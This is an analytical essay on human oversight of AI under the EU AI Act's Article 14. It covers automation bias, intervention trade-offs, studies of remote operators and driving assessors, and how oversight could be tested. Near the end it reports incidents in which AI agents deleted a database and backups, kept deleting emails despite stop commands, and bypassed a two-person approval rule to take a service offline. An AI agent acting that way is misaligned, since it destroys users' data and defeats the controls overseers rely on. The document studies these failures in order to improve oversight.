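The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who carry out the oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions;
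- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Only the last two abilities are ways of stepping in. A person needs the other three to know when to do it.

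The article requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and use. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer's warning about over-reliance will not help much if an employer gives one clerk hundreds of decisions an hour to approve.

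No developer has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

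Article 14 doesn't bind car makers directly, even after those dates. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to motor vehicles, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, Article 14 is not one of them. The Act instead amends the EU's vehicle approval regulations, so any similar requirement for cars has to come through vehicle law. The Act also exempts people who use AI privately from the duties of organisations that use it, so someone whose computer use agent books a holiday has no legal duty under the Act to oversee the agent.

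Few participants in the studies so far would count as overseers in the article's sense.

| | Passenger or customer | Assigned overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests are at stake | Mostly their own | Mostly other people's |
| Training | None | Enough to understand this system |
| Attention | May read or sleep | Has to monitor the system |
| A good intervention | Gets them what they want | Corrects an error |

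The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise it for the safety of everyone on the road, but usually has no training in how its automation fails.

### Why more overrides can make things worse

A person can want to override a correct decision and be content with a wrong one. There are four possible cases.

| | Person intervenes | Person does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Mistaken intervention | Justified restraint |
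| **System is wrong** | Correct intervention | Missed error |

On the Virginia test track and in the Japanese simulator, the car could handle every situation safely, so all the observations belong in the top row. The 57 interventions in Japan show how often people cancelled safe, if perhaps annoying, decisions, but not whether the same people would have noticed a dangerous one. Also counting the times people wanted to intervene doesn't help, because people don't want to correct an error they haven't noticed.

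In this invented example, a remote operator watches a fleet of driverless cars that stop 1,000 times in a week. In 950 of those stops, the car is right to wait and will soon move again. In the other 50, it is stuck and needs a remote driver. At first, calling a remote driver needlessly and missing a stuck car count as equally bad.

| Operator | Needed calls | Needless calls | Stuck cars missed | Bad outcomes |
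|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cautious about calling | 20 | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Quick to call | 30 | 95 | 20 | 115 |

The operator who is quick to intervene does so 125 times instead of 39 and helps more of the stuck cars. But 76% of these interventions interrupt a car that was about to move, and there are more than twice as many bad outcomes as with no operator.

The ranking changes if a missed car is much worse than a needless call. Compared with the cautious operator, the quick one misses 10 fewer cars and makes 76 more needless calls, so quick calling pays off only if a missed car is more than 7.6 times as bad. More generally, let *p* be the chance that the car is stuck, *M* the harm of missing a stuck car and *N* the harm of a needless call. Calling is worthwhile if

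*p × M > (1 − p) × N, which means p > N / (M + N)*

If an unnecessary call does as much harm as missing a stuck car, the operator should call only when the car is more likely stuck than not. If missing a stuck car is ten times as bad, a chance of about 9% that the car is stuck is enough to justify calling.

Mistaken interventions also become a larger share of the total as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 stops leave a car stuck and the quick operator behaves as before, she makes 6 needed interventions and 99 mistaken ones. The mistaken share is now 94%, even though her judgement is no worse.

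### Do people step in at the right times?

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied nearly the same job at Coventry University, using a screen simulation rather than a Wizard-of-Oz setup. Twenty-four people monitored videos from fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles, for 15 minutes each, and called for a remote driver when a vehicle seemed stuck. They could see a timer for each stop and a short message giving the reason. After a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, its video normally gained an amber border to show that the stop was probably temporary. The researchers left out this alert at one vehicle's last stop in each trial.

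People called for help more often without the alert, although the researchers had expected them to miss more stuck vehicles. This happened both when the vehicle only had to wait and when the researchers had designed the situation to prompt a call. The alert therefore reduced the needless calls mentioned in the paper's full title, but also calls that may have been needed. It made people more cautious about calling without necessarily making them better at telling a stuck car from a waiting one. The alert was also missing only at the end of a trial, when participants had learned to expect it, so its absence may have looked like a fault.

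The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to call (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless calls came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The operators could not see their progress, and some suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or more messages.

People mostly did what the vehicle's message implied. When it displayed a request for help, they called 92% of the time, and when it did not, they refrained 94% of the time. This works well if vehicles can detect when they are stuck. But an operator who follows the vehicle's own assessment adds little protection against the failures it does not detect, which are the ones where human oversight matters most. Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. Under that design, a vehicle that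 failed to detect a problem would still send the confirming message, which would reassure the operator when she should be worried.

People with more expertise may depend less on what the machine reports. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an on-road Wizard-of-Oz study of eight senior assessors from the Dutch driving-test organisation, who train new examiners. They sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen. A professional driver imitated a Level 3 system that drives in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The assessors knew beforehand that the automation was simulated, and they did not have to watch the road while the system was on.

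Most of them watched it anyway. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him because of his profession. They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent take-over requests, and took over another 43 times without being asked. They often said they did this because of the flow of traffic, for instance when the car had left a large gap that would irritate other drivers.

The researchers did not score any of the 43 interventions as right or wrong, so the study cannot show that experts intervene well. Some may have been for motorway exits, where the instructions made participants responsible for taking over. The number also depended on the experimenter, because some rides involved more situations that tempted people to step in, such as a growing gap to the car ahead.

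From the assessors' comments, Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that a driving test should check whether a candidate:

- looks all round the car after a take-over request;
- searches for the reason for the request;
- takes over unprompted when the car disrupts the traffic;
- confirms which mode the car is in.

An examiner can observe the first and last of these fairly easily. Searching for a reason is harder to judge, because a person can find one that isn't there. The experimenters were allowed to issue some requests at random, and assessors who saw no cause for a request tended to guess one. One thought the car might have reacted to a motorcyclist, and another suspected traffic lights. The third criterion needs a definition of when the system is wrong. A car that keeps a large gap may be driving correctly, and a candidate who takes over to close it could earn credit for a mistaken intervention.

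The researchers acknowledge that the assessors' alertness is also a poor predictor of ordinary drivers' behaviour, and treat it as the standard a candidate should reach. But a Dutch driving test lasts only about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether a candidate would stay alert after a long, uneventful drive.

Even an attentive overseer may find it hard to judge independently once the machine has given its own judgement. Venerina, Koch and colleagues examined this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. The 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group heard the answers of six supposed fellow participants on a video call. Two other groups heard a synthetic voice that they took for an autonomous AI, though a wizard was playing recordings. For one of these two groups,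 the voice also gave a reason, such as a reference to an ethical principle. A control group heard no one else's answers. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers the other groups heard contradicted what people normally consider right.

The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave none swayed them less. However, their description of the measure is contradictory. They say they counted answers closer to the control group's as conformity, but the AI's answers were the opposite of the control group's. If that description is accurate, the scores would reverse the conclusion. The interviews fit the researchers' interpretation better, since people who heard no reasons often dismissed the AI as undertrained or soulless.

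In the group that heard other people, 56% of the answers participants gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard an AI give reasons and 0.8% in the group that heard an AI give none. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, whereas the human majority changed only what participants said aloud. But participants recorded no judgement before hearing the AI, so the study cannot show that any individual changed their mind. People also had less reason to hide their opinion from a machine.

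If the inference is right, it matters for oversight because an employee who gives in to pressure still knows that she disagrees and could report it later, while one whom the machine has persuaded has no disagreement to report. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons admitted to "something of a hint" but felt that "the authorship was mine". An overseer's assurance that she decided for herself is therefore weak evidence that she did. However, none of these participants had the job of checking the AI, and training or responsibility might have made them more critical.

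### Control for its own sake

So far, an intervention has counted as good only if it corrects an error. But a passenger might want a stop button so that she can get out if she changes her mind or dislikes being driven by a machine. She might argue that it is her journey, and that people have a claim to decide what happens to them even when their control makes nobody safer. Medicine already works this way. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably help her, and her doctor has to accept the refusal.

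By this argument, some overrides should not count as mistakes. If a passenger prefers the coast road to the faster motorway, the right route depends largely on her preference. Recording her override as a mistake would mean assuming that she ought to care most about speed. The needless calls in the example are different because the operator is deciding about other people's journeys.

The claim is strongest for decisions that affect only the person who makes them. It supports a button that ends the trip at the next safe place. It gives much less support to a button that makes a stationary car drive on, such as the "intervene" button in the Delft virtual-reality study, because the car may have stopped for a pedestrian.

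Personal autonomy also does little to justify an overseer's powers. When a recruiter overrules software that ranks job applicants, she is deciding about an applicant's future, not her own. Any claim based on personal autonomy belongs to the applicant, who may want an explanation or an appeal to a human being. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override, and that power has to be justified by better or fairer decisions for the people affected.

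Feeling in control is not enough for human oversight. A disconnected override button might calm a passenger as much as a working button would, but it would give her no say over her journey. People can also exercise autonomy by delegating decisions, and an agent that requires confirmation at every step takes that choice away.

### What a study of oversight would have to measure

There is no settled test of whether an organisation's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an unsolved problem to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias. A Wizard-of-Oz study could supply part of such a test, because the researcher knows which decisions are wrong.

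A researcher could study recruiters who supervise software that shortlists job applicants. The researcher could write the software's decisions in advance and include some that are clearly wrong under the job's published requirements, such as rejecting a driver who holds the required licence. Some errors should be obvious, and others should be visible only to someone who opens the application.

| Measure | What the researcher records |
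|---|---|
| Errors caught | The share of planted errors that the recruiter corrects |
| Mistaken interventions | The share of correct decisions that she changes |
| Time to notice | The time from when an error becomes visible to when she first reacts |
| Recovery | Whether the right result follows, how long it takes, and what nobody can undo |

The researcher should compare these results with those of the software alone, as in the first row of the remote-operator example. Half the recruiters could also record their own decision before seeing the software's. If this half catches more errors than the others, seeing the software's decision first probably weakens people's judgement.

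An override helps only if the overseer notices the error while there is still time to stop it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, which they define to include chatbots. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In another 60, the failure was visible but there was no real opportunity to stop it. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, so an overseer who took a minute to notice would have been too late. The study covers incidents that reached the press and two public databases, so its figures don't show how common such failures are.

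Planting many errors in a session gives a precise result, but it keeps participants suspicious, unlike people whose system rarely fails. Planting one error late in a long session is more realistic, but researchers learn little about any one person. If 15 of 30 recruiters caught their single error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Studies of reliable systems therefore need to be larger, or to plant errors during real work, with someone ready to correct any that the overseer misses.

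Researchers also have to test the controls themselves. In 42 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human failed. In one of them, a user saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly sent it commands to stop from her phone. It deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and ended the program. A study that stopped measuring at her first command would have recorded a success, because she had noticed the error and intervened correctly.

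Approval steps can fail in a similar way. Wang and colleagues warn that people may come to approve requests without examining them, and that an agent may bypass the step. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people had to approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours. Article 14 similarly requires two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. To test such a rule, researchers would have to check whether the two people judge each match independently and whether the system can act without them.

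Researchers need a simulator to stage dangerous errors, and working controls to measure how well people recover from them. The Dutch assessors pressed two buttons to signal a takeover, but the professional driver kept driving. The study could therefore record when the assessors wanted control, but not how well they would have driven.
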